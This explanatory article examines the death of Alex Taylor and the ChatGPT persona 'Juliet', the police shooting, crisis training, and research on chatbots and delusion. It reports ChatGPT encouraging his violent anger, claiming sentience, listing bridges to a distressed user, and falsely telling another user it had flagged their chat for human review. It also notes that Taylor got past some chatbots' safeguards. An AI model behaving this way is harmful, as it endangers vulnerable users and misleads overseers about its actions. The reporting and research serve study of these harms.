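# The death of Alex Taylor and the ChatGPT persona "Juliet"

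## Who was Alex Taylor, and what was "Juliet"?

Alexander (Alex) Taylor was a 35-year-old man from Port St. Lucie, Florida, whom police shot dead outside his home on 25 April 2025. The officers were responding to a domestic violence call. Police said he ran at them with a butcher knife, according to NBC Miami's *35-year-old man with knife fatally shot by officers in Port St. Lucie*. In the weeks before his death, Taylor had come to believe that a conscious being named Juliet lived inside ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot. He considered her his lover and believed that OpenAI had killed her.

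Juliet was a persona, a character that a chatbot plays, with a name and a steady manner of speaking. People ask chatbots to play tutors, detectives and dead poets every day, but we still need to explain how such a character can stay consistent over hundreds of messages, and why it can then seem to die.

### How a chatbot keeps up a character

ChatGPT runs on a large language model, a program that writes text by predicting what comes next. Its developers first train the model on an enormous amount of writing, much of it from the internet, adjusting its internal numbers until it predicts well. They then train it further on examples and ratings of good replies, so that it answers a question instead of just continuing the text. When a user sends a message, the model computes a probability for every word, or piece of a word, that could follow the conversation so far. The software picks one, adds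 it to the text, and runs the model again. A reply of a few paragraphs takes hundreds of these rounds.

Raw Story's *'You were supposed to break'* calls this word association based on statistical patterns, which is crude but roughly right. An essay on the website of the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI, gives a better picture by comparing chatbots to performers in improvised comedy, who accept whatever premise a partner offers and build on it. The essay also notes that the company sets the scene before the user arrives by placing hidden instructions at the start of the conversation.

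ChatGPT could produce all of this without a second being behind the persona. Once a conversation contains a few messages in Juliet's voice, the most likely continuation is another one, and each new message gives the model more of the character to continue. Pet names, promises and old quarrels recur because they are still in the text. ChatGPT's memory function can also carry material from one chat into later ones.

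A chatbot's responses can fit one person very closely. *Hallucinating with AI* (2025), a philosophy paper on chatbots and delusion, discusses Jaswant Singh Chail, an Englishman who in 2021 talked over his "mission" with a chatbot girlfriend before police found him in the grounds of Windsor Castle. According to the paper, the chatbot responded directly to what Chail told it and helped to sustain delusional thinking that was his own. The Danish psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard warned in 2023 that such exchanges easily give the impression that "there is a real person at the other end". Cuthbertson's *ChatGPT is pushing people towards mania, psychosis and death* quotes this warning in connection with Taylor's death.

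A persona that exists only as a pattern in text is easily lost or changed. A user who opens a new chat may find that the character has gone, or that the memory function has kept only a thin version of it. Even within one chat, a model can read only a limited amount of text at once, so in a very long exchange the messages that first set up the character may fall outside that limit. And if the user starts writing about danger, the model becomes likely to write the character as being in danger.

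Other changes come from the company. Fortune (2025) reported that when OpenAI released its GPT-5 model in August 2025, users complained that it lacked the warmth of the previous one. Safeguards, meaning the training and filters meant to stop a chatbot from giving harmful replies, can also make a chatbot seem less warm. Early in 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot gave hostile replies to some of the people testing it. The company capped the number of consecutive questions on a topic, and according to WGBH (2023), the bot then responded to many questions by politely refusing to continue. A filter, a new model and a lost stretch of conversation all look much the same to the user, because in each case somebody familiar seems to have stopped answering or to have changed.

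### Where the account comes from

At first the shooting was a local story about policing. Three days later, WPTV, a television station in West Palm Beach, interviewed Taylor's father, Kent. The report covered police procedures and training and did not mention a chatbot.

Kashmir Hill made the connection public on 13 June 2025, in an article for The New York Times (2025) about people whose conversations with ChatGPT had drawn them into delusions. For Taylor's case, she drew on his father's account and the chats. Later that month, Rolling Stone published an investigation based on the transcripts. Of the articles that relayed its findings, *ChatGPT Encouraged Man as He Swore to Kill Sam Altman* (Al-Sibai) gives the most detail, though *An ex-OpenAI researcher's study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation* (Nolan, 2025) includes several points it leaves out. Around the same time, Kent Taylor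 spoke about the chatbot on local television, in WPTV's *Port St. Lucie father warns of AI concerns after son's deadly encounter*.

Nearly everything comes from either the memory of Alex's father, Kent Taylor, or transcripts from which journalists chose the quotations. The two agree on the main events, but they are not quite independent because Kent Taylor was a source for all three outlets.

### Taylor before Juliet

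Kent Taylor, 64, described his son to WPTV as a man who cared for people and felt the weight of the world. He said Alex had been diagnosed with bipolar disorder, which causes episodes of mania and depression, and schizophrenia, a psychotic illness. People in psychosis lose touch with reality, often through hallucinations or through delusions, which are false beliefs that persist despite contrary evidence.

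Rolling Stone gave a different list, which Nolan summarises as Asperger's syndrome (an older name for a form of autism), bipolar disorder and schizoaffective disorder. Schizoaffective disorder combines the psychotic symptoms of schizophrenia with episodes of mania or depression, so a relative might describe it as "bipolar and schizophrenia", although a psychiatrist would not normally diagnose schizophrenia and schizoaffective disorder together. The first list has been repeated more widely, including in Cuthbertson's article and the OECD's *Fatal Police Shooting After AI-Driven Psychosis Involving ChatGPT* (2025), a summary that software generated from a press report for the organisation's monitor of AI incidents. This repetition is not further evidence for the first list, and none of the outlets that relay either list quotes a medical record. According to both lists, Taylor had an illness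 that can bring on psychosis before Juliet.

He had also used ChatGPT before without any trouble, his father told the Times. That changed early in 2025, when he began using it to help with a novel. Kent Taylor described the book to WPTV as a dystopia about "elite corporations that had taken over the world through the use of AI".

No outlet has published the drafts or the chats about them, so that plot should be treated with caution as an explanation for the tragedy. But the fiction writing is relevant, because someone who writes fiction with a chatbot wants it to accept invented premises and extend them, and nothing in the text reliably marks where the story stops. *ChatGPT promised to help her find her soulmate. Then it betrayed her* (Bond, 2026) describes another writer, Micky Small, a Californian screenwriter who had used ChatGPT to outline and workshop her scripts. Her conversations also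 changed in the spring of 2025, and she spent two months in what the article calls an AI rabbit hole.

Taylor gave up the novel and turned to the technology itself. He wanted to make a "moral" AI that would "mimic the human soul", as his father put it to WPTV. According to Al-Sibai, he gave Eastern Orthodox Christian texts to ChatGPT, Claude (from the American company Anthropic) and the Chinese company DeepSeek's chatbot. His father has acknowledged that Taylor got past some of the chatbots' safeguards.

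Taylor probably built less this way than he thought. Pasting scripture into a chat does not retrain the model. The text becomes part of the conversation, and the model draws on its vocabulary and themes when it replies. If a user pastes in theology and questions about the soul, the replies will tend to be about souls. Taylor hoped to awaken a soul, so he could easily have seen such replies as progress.

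### Two weeks with Juliet

The accounts differ on where Juliet came from. According to WPTV, Kent Taylor said his son named the chatbot. Cuthbertson writes that Alex Taylor "created" the character with ChatGPT. Al-Sibai, retelling Rolling Stone's account, writes that ChatGPT took on a new voice as a result of his experiments. Given how personas work, these accounts may be compatible. Alex could have supplied the name, or only the kind of conversation in which a name was likely to turn up, and the model would have filled in the rest. The transcripts would show whether Alex or ChatGPT first wrote "Juliet", but that detail is not in the published accounts.

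It is also not certain which model was involved. It was probably GPT-4o, which was ChatGPT's default at the time, according to eWeek's *Inside the AI Conversations Pushing People to the Brink* (2025). Kent Taylor told WPTV that during the quarrel on the day of the shooting, he had called "Claude AI" an echo chamber for his son's thoughts. His son did use Claude as well, so he may not have misspoken. But every account that draws on the transcripts places Juliet in ChatGPT.

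The affair lasted just under two weeks. Kent Taylor says it ended in mid-April, so it must have begun around the start of the month. He still has notebooks with hundreds of messages between his son and the AI, and WPTV's reporter found deep conversations with Juliet in them. "It was the emotional bond that made her feel real," Kent Taylor told the station.

Other users met similar figures. Hill's article also described Allyson, a mother of two who believed that Kael, a non-physical being from her ChatGPT sessions, was her true partner. *YES! YES! I absolutely love this insight!* (2026), a study of the affirming way in which chatbots talk, quotes a lawsuit over the death of another ChatGPT user, Joe Ceccanti. According to the lawsuit, the chatbot led him to believe that it was a sentient being named SEL that could control the world if he freed "her" from "her box". Science fiction has long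 featured captive or hidden minds in machines, and models learn from a great deal of it. This makes it less surprising that ChatGPT could produce a character like Juliet, and that the character had enemies, though it doesn't explain why Taylor believed in her.

### The "murder" and the search

In mid-April, the messages in Juliet's voice began to describe Juliet dying. Kent Taylor recalled them to WPTV as "They are killing me, it hurts," and said Juliet had asked his son for revenge. He told Rolling Stone much the same. The transcripts, as Al-Sibai relays them, also contain Juliet's narration of its own murder by OpenAI, so his recollection is not the only evidence for this episode.

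None of the accounts offers any sign that OpenAI did something to the persona at that moment. A filter might have intervened, or the chat might have become too long for the model to read in full. There might also have been no technical cause, and the model simply continued a story about a secret, powerful AI and the corporation that owned it. The messages can't show which of these happened, because a chatbot produces statements about its own situation by the same process of prediction as everything else it writes. In a case Nolan describes, ChatGPT repeatedly assured Allan Brooks, a Canadian businessman with a delusion about mathematics, that it had flagged their conversation for review by people at OpenAI. It had no means of doing so. Steven Adler, who had worked on safety at OpenAI for years, found the assurances so convincing that he asked the company whether they were true, and it confirmed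 that they were not.

Adler could doubt his own knowledge, so it is easy to see how Taylor took Juliet's dying message at face value. "I've never seen a human being mourn as hard as he did," Taylor's father said. "He was inconsolable. I held him."

Taylor then searched ChatGPT for traces of Juliet. According to Al-Sibai's summary of the chat logs, he came to think that OpenAI had killed her because she had revealed her powers. Later he suspected the company of taunting him in his grief. A search like this will almost always seem to find something, because anyone who asks a chatbot about a lost companion has to describe her, and the model can use the description to write something that sounds like her, or like a hint of her. When the imitation is slightly off, a grieving and suspicious reader may well take it for mockery.

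Taylor also asked ChatGPT for pictures of Juliet. According to Al-Sibai, it produced violent portraits of a murdered woman with brown hair. No outlet has published the wording of his requests, so it is impossible to tell how much of the violence he had asked for. If he described a killing, the image generator would be expected to depict one, but Taylor must have seen the pictures as confirmation of what he believed.

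He directed his anger at OpenAI's leaders, many of whom he began to believe were Nazis, and wrote of killing Sam Altman, the chief executive. Suggest, a celebrity news site that summarised Hill's article, adds that he asked ChatGPT for information about the executives and threatened a "river of blood" in San Francisco. Suggest is a weak source, but it attributes both details to the Times. It does not report whether ChatGPT gave him any of the information.

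The replies that Rolling Stone found in the transcripts are the most damaging part of the record for OpenAI. ChatGPT urged Taylor to "burn it all down" and answered his rage with "You should want blood. You're not wrong." Al-Sibai places this encouragement in the days leading up to Taylor's death. Nolan, drawing on the same investigation, describes encouraging replies to threats that Taylor made on 25 April itself, before the safety filters came on and the chatbot urged him to seek help. Both may be right, but the published excerpts are too few to establish whether the encouragement went on for days or only for part of one.

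Taylor had also stopped taking his psychiatric medication without his father knowing. Al-Sibai does not say when. Taylor may have stopped before April, in which case he was unmedicated when he met Juliet, or after the "murder", when he may already have been grieving.

The complete transcripts would answer several of these questions, but they do not appear to be public. Most of the missing text is Taylor's own messages. A chatbot's reply depends on everything earlier in the conversation, so a quotation alone doesn't show what ChatGPT was responding to. When WPTV spoke to Kent Taylor in June, he was still waiting for his son's laptop to be returned.

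Short accounts of the case in databases and research papers contain some errors. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1106* groups Taylor with several other users under the date 13 June 2025, the day Hill's article was published and seven weeks after he died. *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions* (2025) and *Lost in Delusion* (2026), two papers that use real cases to examine how chatbots respond to people in distress, both misspell the persona's name as "Juliette". The first also lists the case under homicide, although Taylor killed no one.

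## What happened on 25 April 2025, and could the police have acted differently?

The quarrel that ended in the shooting was about the chatbot. Kent Taylor told his son that the AI was an "echo chamber" and that its conversations weren't based in fact, according to The New York Times' *They Asked an A.I. Chatbot Questions. The Answers Sent Them Spiraling* (2025). Alex punched him in the face. "I'll regret this for the rest of my life," Kent Taylor told WPTV about the remark. In Rolling Stone's version, which Al-Sibai relays, he said he did not want to hear what "that echo box" had to say, and in the version he gave WPTV, the chatbot was Claude. All three versions come from him and mean much the same.

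Kent Taylor called 911 and reported that his son had battered him, so the officers were responding to a domestic violence call. According to Al-Sibai, he hoped the police would lock his son up safely. Alex then took a butcher knife from the kitchen and said he would commit "suicide by cop", that is, die by provoking officers into using deadly force. His father called again and, according to The New York Times, warned the police that his son was mentally ill and that they should bring nonlethal weapons.

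When WPTV interviewed him in June, the police had not released the recordings of either call, and no later report of their release has surfaced. The account of the second call therefore rests largely on his word. The police chief, Leo Niemczyk, partly supported it on the evening of the shooting, when he told reporters about "statements about a suicide by cop potential as the officers were arriving", so somebody had evidently passed that warning on. It is unclear from published accounts whether the officers also knew about the illness, the knife and the request for nonlethal weapons.

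### The last exchange with ChatGPT

Alex sat outside the house and opened ChatGPT on his phone. He wrote that he was dying that day and asked to talk to Juliet. In transcripts that Al-Sibai quotes, Alex also told the chatbot that the police were coming and that he intended to make them shoot him. ChatGPT replied "You are not alone" and offered crisis counselling resources.

OpenAI says its models should behave roughly this way. In a statement to Futurism for *People Are Being Involuntarily Committed, Jailed After Spiraling Into "ChatGPT Psychosis"* (2025), it said it designs them to encourage users who discuss suicide to seek help from professionals or loved ones, and in some cases to offer links to crisis hotlines.

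By then the reply could do little, because a crisis line helps people who are willing to call it, and Taylor was waiting for the police with a knife. None of the published accounts suggests that ChatGPT alerted anyone, but an alert at that point would have added little to what his father had already told the dispatcher. A plain statement that the user is about to die is also one of the easier warning signs for a safeguard to catch. Someone would have had more time to intervene after Taylor's earlier threats against OpenAI's executives, which ChatGPT had encouraged.

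### The shooting

Two officers reached the Spanish Lakes Golf Village, where the Taylors lived, at about 3:30 p.m. Niemczyk's fullest account is in WPTV's *Police in Port St. Lucie shoot man after he 'charged them'* (2025). He said the officers got out of their vehicles, walked around a corner and met a man charging at them with a knife. They told him to drop it, he kept coming, and they shot him in the street. Several bullets hit Taylor in the chest, and he died in hospital. Neither officer was hurt.

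The chief also said that the officers were approaching the house carefully when Taylor "exited the house and charged them". That doesn't quite fit the other accounts, in which Taylor was already waiting outside. Taylor may have gone back in, or the chief may have been speaking imprecisely a few hours after the event. The difference matters because officers might have seen a man sitting in the open from a distance, or learned from his father where he was, whereas a man bursting out of a door would have given them almost no warning.

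On the following Monday the department released a photograph of the knife and 30 seconds of body camera video. According to WPTV, the video shows two officers arriving and Taylor charging towards them with a knife. The station paused it when the police fired several shots. The clip supports the chief's central claim that Taylor ran at the officers with a weapon, and it suggests that very little time passed between their arrival and the charge.

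It is less certain that officers told Taylor to drop the knife. NBC Miami attributes that claim to the police, and WPTV's description of the video doesn't mention any such commands. The 30-second clip that the department selected for release is also too short to show what the dispatcher had told the officers, or whether they had discussed how to approach a man who wanted them to shoot him.

### What the chief and the father disagree about

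Niemczyk said the same evening that a preliminary review showed the shooting was justified. "These officers didn't have time to plan anything less than lethal whatsoever," he told reporters, according to WPTV. "They just reacted with what they had to do at the time." He stood by this the following Monday and again in June, each time expressing sympathy for everyone involved, including the family.

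Kent Taylor called the death a tragedy that "could and should have been avoided", and said it raised questions about the department's policies, procedures and training. He told WPTV that by June some of his anger had subsided, but none of his frustration had. He believed the officers had broken their department's protocols. "There was no crisis intervention team. There was no de-escalation," he said. In his view, the police had no reason to treat a mental health crisis as a tactical situation. The department answered the station's questions by restating the chief's position, which did not address the lack of a crisis intervention team.

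The two men are mostly talking about different periods. Niemczyk is talking about the few seconds after the officers turned the corner, and about those he is probably right. The department did own less lethal weapons. It had trained officers with Tasers the year before, as part of what WPTV called a million-dollar upgrade in police technology. But a Taser fires two wired probes, and if either misses or fails to get through clothing, the weapon may not stop anyone. Officers facing a knife therefore usually want one officer to hold the Taser while another covers with a gun, and they have to agree on that beforehand.

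Kent Taylor's argument starts with his second call, in which he asked for nonlethal weapons before any officers arrived. If his request reached them in time, they could have done some of this planning on the way. The chief's statement doesn't mention that possibility.

### The official investigation

The Florida Department of Law Enforcement, the state's investigative police agency, took over the case on the day of the shooting. The two officers, each with about three years in their department, went on paid administrative leave, which is standard procedure.

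In Florida, the local prosecutor, called the State Attorney, can decide after such an investigation whether the shooting was justified. After police shot an armed man in Titusville, for example, the state agency sent its findings to that office, which ruled the shooting justified, according to FOX 35 Orlando's *Titusville police officers shooting of armed man was justified, state attorney says*. No such decision in Taylor's case has come to light, nor has any grand jury finding or lawsuit by the family against the city. This is weak evidence that none exists, because prosecutors can close a case without the press noticing.

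Even a ruling in the officers' favour would not settle Kent Taylor's complaint. The Space Coast Rocket's *State Attorney Concludes Officer-Involved Shooting Was Justified* explains that a State Attorney's finding covers only criminal liability, not whether officers broke department policy or whether the city owes damages. Florida law permits deadly force when a person reasonably believes it necessary to prevent imminent death or great bodily harm. Shooting a man who is running at close range with a butcher knife will nearly always meet that test, however badly the police prepared.

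On 15 May 2025, twenty days after Taylor died, the US Supreme Court ruled in Barnes v. Felix that courts judging whether police used excessive force must consider the events that led up to it, not only the moment of threat. In a civil claim, a lawyer for the family could have used this ruling to bring in the second 911 call, although the court did not decide how to treat officers who help to create the danger.

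### What crisis intervention teams do

The "team" that Kent Taylor felt was missing usually consists of specially trained patrol officers rather than a separate squad. In the model that police in Memphis, Tennessee, developed in 1988, these officers take about 40 hours of training in recognising mental illness and calming people down, and dispatchers learn to identify the calls that need them. The programme also arranges for a hospital or clinic to take people whom the officers would otherwise have to arrest. Memphis set it up after a mother called for help and officers killed her son, who had a history of mental illness and was holding a knife.

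Some departments go further and send a clinician with an officer. This works best when nobody is armed, because a clinician would normally stay back until the police had dealt with a knife.

The evidence that the training reduces force is weaker than its popularity suggests. *The Police-Based Crisis Intervention Team (CIT) Model* (Michael Compton and colleagues, 2014) compared 91 officers who had taken the training with 89 who had not, using the officers' own reports on 1,063 encounters. In general, training did not predict how much force an officer used. However, trained officers had twice the odds of reporting that they had gone no further than talking or negotiating. Their odds of arresting the person were about half those of untrained officers, and their odds of referring the person to treatment or taking them there were 70 per cent higher.

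A review by Michael Rogers and colleagues (2019), *Effectiveness of Police Crisis Intervention Training Programs*, reached a similar conclusion. Officers liked the training and felt that they used less force, and it probably diverted some people from jail to psychiatric care. But the review found little evidence of an effect on objective measures of injuries or use of force. Police in the United States fatally shot about 1,000 people in 2018, around a quarter of whom had a mental illness. Effects on deaths are even harder to study because these shootings are spread over thousands of departments, leaving too few for most studies to detect a change.

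Training in tactics has had better results. The Police Executive Research Forum, a policing research organisation in Washington, designed a course for encounters with people in crisis who have no gun, including those with knives. It teaches officers to keep their distance, take cover and slow the encounter down to make time to talk. *Assessing the Impact of De-escalation Training on Police Behavior* (Robin Engel and colleagues, 2022) evaluated the course in Louisville, Kentucky, and reports that uses of force fell by 28 per cent and injuries to officers by 36 per cent. Most of those incidents were far less serious than a shooting, so the figures don't show how likely the course was to have saved Taylor. They do suggest that the early part of an encounter is worth training for.

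### What could have changed in Port St. Lucie

WPTV gives the officers' years of service but doesn't mention whether either had crisis training. Even if both had, they could have made little use of it once Taylor was running at them, because calming someone down takes minutes and a person can cover about 20 feet in a second and a half. An order to drop a knife also relies on the person's fear of being shot, so it gave Taylor, who wanted to be shot, no reason to stop.

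Trained officers would have had more options before they reached the corner. Knowing that an armed man hoped to provoke them, they could have parked further away, kept a vehicle between themselves and the house, and waited for more officers with less-lethal weapons. Someone could have phoned Kent Taylor to ask exactly where his son was. The officers might also have tried to speak to Alex first by phone or loudspeaker.

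A serious objection to waiting is that officers who hang back on a domestic violence call may leave the victim alone with his attacker. Alex had just punched his father, who had called 911, and had since picked up a knife. If Alex was outside and his father was safely indoors, the police had a good case for taking their time, but they needed to know that, and it isn't clear that they did.

Talking might have failed as well. Taylor had told ChatGPT what he meant to do, and he could have charged at officers standing behind a car. Still, people in a delusional crisis can sometimes respond to help at a late stage. Futurism describes a man whose work with ChatGPT had led him into paranoid delusions within ten days. His wife called 911, and when police and an ambulance arrived, he was in the backyard, trying to speak to an officer "backwards through time". He then had a moment of clarity and agreed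 to go into care. The article mentions no weapon and no wish to be shot, which makes his case much easier than Taylor's.

Sending more officers does not guarantee a better outcome either. WPTV's *Police release body-camera video after Port St. Lucie shootout* describes another case, in which six officers from the same department responded to a call about a man whose mother had reported concerns about his behaviour. An exchange of gunfire left the man dead and a sergeant critically injured.

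So the father's criticism is strongest as a point about preparation, but its strength depends on how much warning the officers had, which no outlet has been able to establish. If the warning reached them only as they were parking, two crisis-trained officers would probably have faced the same charge and fired. With five or ten minutes' notice, the officers could have chosen not to walk around that corner. The dispatch log should record when Kent Taylor made his second call, when the dispatcher passed it on and when the officers arrived.

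## Did ChatGPT cause the delusion or feed an existing illness?

People who blame ChatGPT for Taylor's delusion may mean that he would have stayed well in April 2025 without Juliet. Or they may make the weaker claim that he was already becoming ill and the chatbot made his beliefs firmer and more dangerous. A sceptic would answer that an episode was coming anyway, and that ChatGPT only supplied its content because Taylor was spending so much of his time with chatbots.

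The published facts best fit the weaker claim that ChatGPT fed an existing illness. They don't rule out that ChatGPT triggered the episode, and some of them also fit the sceptical view that it made little difference.

### What the facts of the case support

Taylor's earlier diagnoses make it hard to argue that ChatGPT caused psychosis in a healthy man. Harvard Gazette's *What to make of AI psychosis* (2026) describes a typology in which a chatbot is a "catalyst" if it triggers psychotic symptoms in someone with no history of them, and an "amplifier" if it worsens them in someone with such a history. By that definition, ChatGPT can't have been a catalyst for Taylor. But bipolar and schizoaffective disorder usually come in episodes, with better periods in between, and we can't tell from a diagnosis whether an episode was due that spring.

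Taylor had used ChatGPT earlier without trouble, so the chatbot alone wasn't enough to cause the delusion. Several things could explain what changed in early 2025. He had begun to hold long conversations about souls and conscious machines, and OpenAI had updated the model several times. His health may also have been getting worse for unrelated reasons, in which case his interest in machine souls could have been an early symptom.

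The best evidence that ChatGPT did not cause the delusion is that Taylor had stopped taking his medication, which makes a relapse of these illnesses much more likely. But this supports that view only if he stopped before he came to believe in Juliet, and the date he stopped is unknown. Al-Sibai writes that his unmedicated illness was "no doubt triggered" by his attempts to get pictures of Juliet, but cites no clinician. He was already mourning her when he asked for the pictures, so they can't have started the delusion.

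Medication and chatbot use can also affect each other. In the case report *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, doctors concluded that a chatbot was one of several factors that influenced their patient's behaviour and engagement with treatment, but not the main cause of the psychosis. Taylor does not discuss his medication with ChatGPT in any of the published excerpts.

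Juliet's messages about her own death are harder for the sceptic to explain. People with psychosis often find personal messages in broadcasts that contain none, but the plea for revenge that Taylor's father described to WPTV was addressed to Taylor. His own messages may have steered the chatbot towards that scene, but the chatbot still wrote it and gave him someone to avenge.

ChatGPT endorsed Taylor's anger after he had come to believe that OpenAI had killed Juliet. Those replies are therefore not evidence of how the delusion began, but they are the best evidence that ChatGPT strengthened it. They prove that the chatbot agreed with him, though it is less certain that its agreement changed what he believed or did, because he was already furious.

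A single case can't settle this, because nobody can know what would have happened that April without ChatGPT. Complete transcripts would show who first brought up Juliet's powers and her death, and whether Taylor wrote with more certainty after the chatbot had agreed with him. The published excerpts can't show this, and they may leave out replies in which ChatGPT disagreed. Even complete transcripts wouldn't show how he was sleeping or what earlier episodes had been like. In the Harvard Gazette interview, a researcher behind the typology calls the catalyst role "very hard to prove, especially just from media reports".

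### Why chatbots agree with their users

Most explanations of these cases begin with sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with and flatter its user even when the user is wrong. Much of it comes from the last stage of training, which OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes. The model writes responses to a prompt, and the company scores them with a mixture of "reward signals", including whether a response is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The company then adjusts the model to make high-scoring responses more likely.

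Users tend to like agreement. They may approve of a response because it is right or because it flatters them, and training on their approval makes both kinds of response more likely. The other training signals have to limit the flattery. This training happened before Taylor's chats, across a great many conversations, and it made agreement a likely response to whatever he wrote.

In the week Taylor died, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, probably the model behind Juliet, too sycophantic. The release began on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished on the 25th, the day of the shooting. The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main signal that had been restraining sycophancy. Some of its expert testers had felt that the model was slightly off, but the company had no specific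 test for sycophancy before release, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. By OpenAI's own account, the new version was capable of "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions". The company changed the model's hidden instructions late on Sunday and began withdrawing the update on Monday 28 April.

That description fits the replies in Taylor's transcripts well, but the update came too late to explain Juliet, who had "died" in mid-April. OpenAI doesn't date its small trial, so there is a slim chance he had the new version early, though nothing suggests he did. The update could have affected his last day. According to Nolan, ChatGPT replied encouragingly to Taylor's threats on 25 April, when the release was nearly or fully complete.

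Earlier versions had a milder form of the same fault, though perhaps only slightly milder. OpenAI acknowledges that it had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o "for a while". Hill and Valentino-DeVries report in *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* that in March 2025 the company's leaders received a wave of puzzling emails from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. That same month, researchers from OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology published a monthlong study of 981 people. Those who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average, and heavy users' conversations sometimes included pet names and discussions of AI consciousness. The study shows that conversations like Taylor's were already happening, but it doesn't show that ChatGPT harmed these users, because unhappy people may use chatbots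 more.

### How a conversation can feed a belief

Sycophancy is a better explanation for ChatGPT's agreement with Taylor than for Juliet's persistence. Juliet persisted because the model tends to continue the pattern of the text already in the chat. This tendency also works against the safeguards, since the more of Juliet's messages the chat contains, the less likely the model is to explain that she is fictional.

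*DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect using 589 stretches of chat from 18 people who had experienced delusions while using chatbots. The researchers gave each model a conversation up to a certain message, had it write the next reply, and used another model to judge that reply. When they added 350 earlier messages, the models failed to discourage self-harm in users with suicidal thoughts 41.1 per cent of the time, up from 30.0 per cent.

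The choice of model also made a large difference. Given the same messages from the same users, GPT-4o produced delusional content, such as endorsing a false belief or claiming to be sentient, at a rate of 50.3 per cent, compared with 32.3 per cent for the older GPT-4 Turbo and 15.6 per cent for the newer GPT-5.4. A chatbot evidently doesn't have to affirm a deluded person's beliefs. Moore and colleagues deliberately chose conversations that had gone badly, so ordinary chats would give much lower figures.

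A user's beliefs may also grow as he and the model respond to each other. Suppose he writes that the company seems to be hiding something about Juliet. The model treats the suspicion as true and adds a detail. The user takes this as confirmation from somebody who would know, so his next message is more certain and more specific, which gives the model more to build on.

Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, looked for this loop in the chat logs of 19 people, about 390,000 messages. In their statistical model, each delusional message makes further delusional messages more likely, and this effect fades over time. The model estimates how strong the effect is and how quickly it fades, from user to chatbot, from chatbot to user, and from each of them to their own later messages. When the researchers removed the chatbot's influence on the user, as if the chatbot only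 echoed the user, the model fitted the logs significantly worse.

Users' effect on the chatbot was strong but brief, halving in about half a turn. The chatbot's effect on users was weaker at first but lasted longer, and was the larger of the two after about two turns. The biggest influence overall was the effect of the chatbot's earlier messages on its later ones. In about a quarter of the chatbot's messages, this effect raised the odds of delusional content at least sevenfold. On these figures, Juliet could have persisted partly because ChatGPT kept building on what it had written as Juliet, even when Taylor added little.

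The study does not prove that chatbots cause delusions. Several sleepless nights, for instance, could make someone write more delusional messages whatever the chatbot replied. The chatbot's replies might still predict those messages, because they reflect the state the person was already in. The logs also record what people wrote, which may differ from what they believed. Mehta and colleagues note that an experiment would be the best test, but that deliberately provoking delusional episodes would be unethical.

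*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) counted chatbot behaviours in nearly the same collection of logs. In the three messages after a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times more likely to express romantic interest and 3.9 times more likely to claim or imply that it was sentient. Users expressed violent thoughts about others in 82 messages. The chatbot encouraged those thoughts in a third of cases and discouraged violence in 16.7 per cent. One sentence in the paper puts encouragement at 17 per cent, apparently a mix-up with the figure for discouragement. These studies of real logs draw on largely the same people, so they shouldn't be treated as independent confirmation of one another.

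### Tests with invented users

Other researchers write the user's part themselves to control what the chatbot has to answer. In 2025 a Stanford team led by Jared Moore tested chatbots as therapists. In one exchange that Cuthbertson describes, a researcher told ChatGPT about losing a job and asked where to find the tallest bridges in New York. ChatGPT expressed sympathy and listed three bridges. The team found that the chatbots expressed stigma towards people with mental illness and sometimes encouraged delusional thinking.

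In a larger test of delusional statements in 2026, Elaine Shen and colleagues gave ChatGPT 79 statements that a person with psychosis might make and 79 ordinary ones for comparison (The Washington Times, 2026). The free version was the most likely to affirm the disturbed thinking. According to Psychiatric News' *ChatGPT Unwittingly Reinforces Users' Psychotic Ideations*, the researchers called every tested version's rate of poor responses unacceptable in a clinical or public health setting.

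Implied delusions may be harder for a chatbot to handle than obvious ones. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* describes a test by Yeung and colleagues in which simulated users expressed increasingly delusional thoughts. The chatbots were especially prone to reinforce delusions that the users only implied. Much of what Taylor wrote in the early weeks was probably of this kind, since a request for help with a dystopian novel or a question about the soul would be unlikely to trigger a safeguard.

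These tests are good evidence of how chatbots behave, but not of how they affect people. *AI Psychosis (2026)* built its simulated users from old Reddit posts and measured delusion-related language. It warns against treating the scores as a measure of belief. A simulated user can't become ill, so whether bad replies worsen delusions has to be studied in patients.

### What psychiatrists have found in patients

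Østergaard's 2023 warning was a hypothesis that the cognitive dissonance of corresponding with something so lifelike, while knowing it to be a machine, might fuel delusions in people prone to psychosis. Two years later, doctors from Britain's National Health Service and King's College London reviewed reported cases and found growing evidence that chatbots could contribute to the onset or worsening of psychotic symptoms. A co-author told Cuthbertson that psychiatric disorders "rarely appear out of nowhere", but that chatbot use could be a "precipitating factor". Such a review can suggest a pattern, but it is limited by any information missing from the case reports.

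Østergaard's group later searched the medical records of about 54,000 Danish psychiatric patients for "ChatGPT", "chatbot" and misspellings such as "ChatGBT". PsyPost's *AI and mental health* reports that the group found 181 relevant notes on 126 patients. Two of the researchers read the notes and judged that chatbot use might have harmed 38 patients, 11 of whom had worsening delusions. Doctors don't routinely ask about chatbots, so the search probably missed cases, and the notes can't show how those 38 patients would have fared without chatbots.

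Zachary Bergson and colleagues ran a larger search at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee, summarised in Psychiatric News' *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (2026). Among 215,712 people who had received mental health care there since December 2022, they classified 28 as having psychosis linked to chatbot use. The chatbot had worsened existing symptoms in 64 per cent of these cases and had rarely brought on new ones. Of the 28 patients, 61 per cent were in their first episode, but Taylor presumably was not, given his earlier diagnoses.

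The same search found another 28 patients who had delusions about AI but no recorded use of generative AI. For them, the sceptic seems right that AI was only the subject of the delusion. Taylor's case is different because the chatbot answered him.

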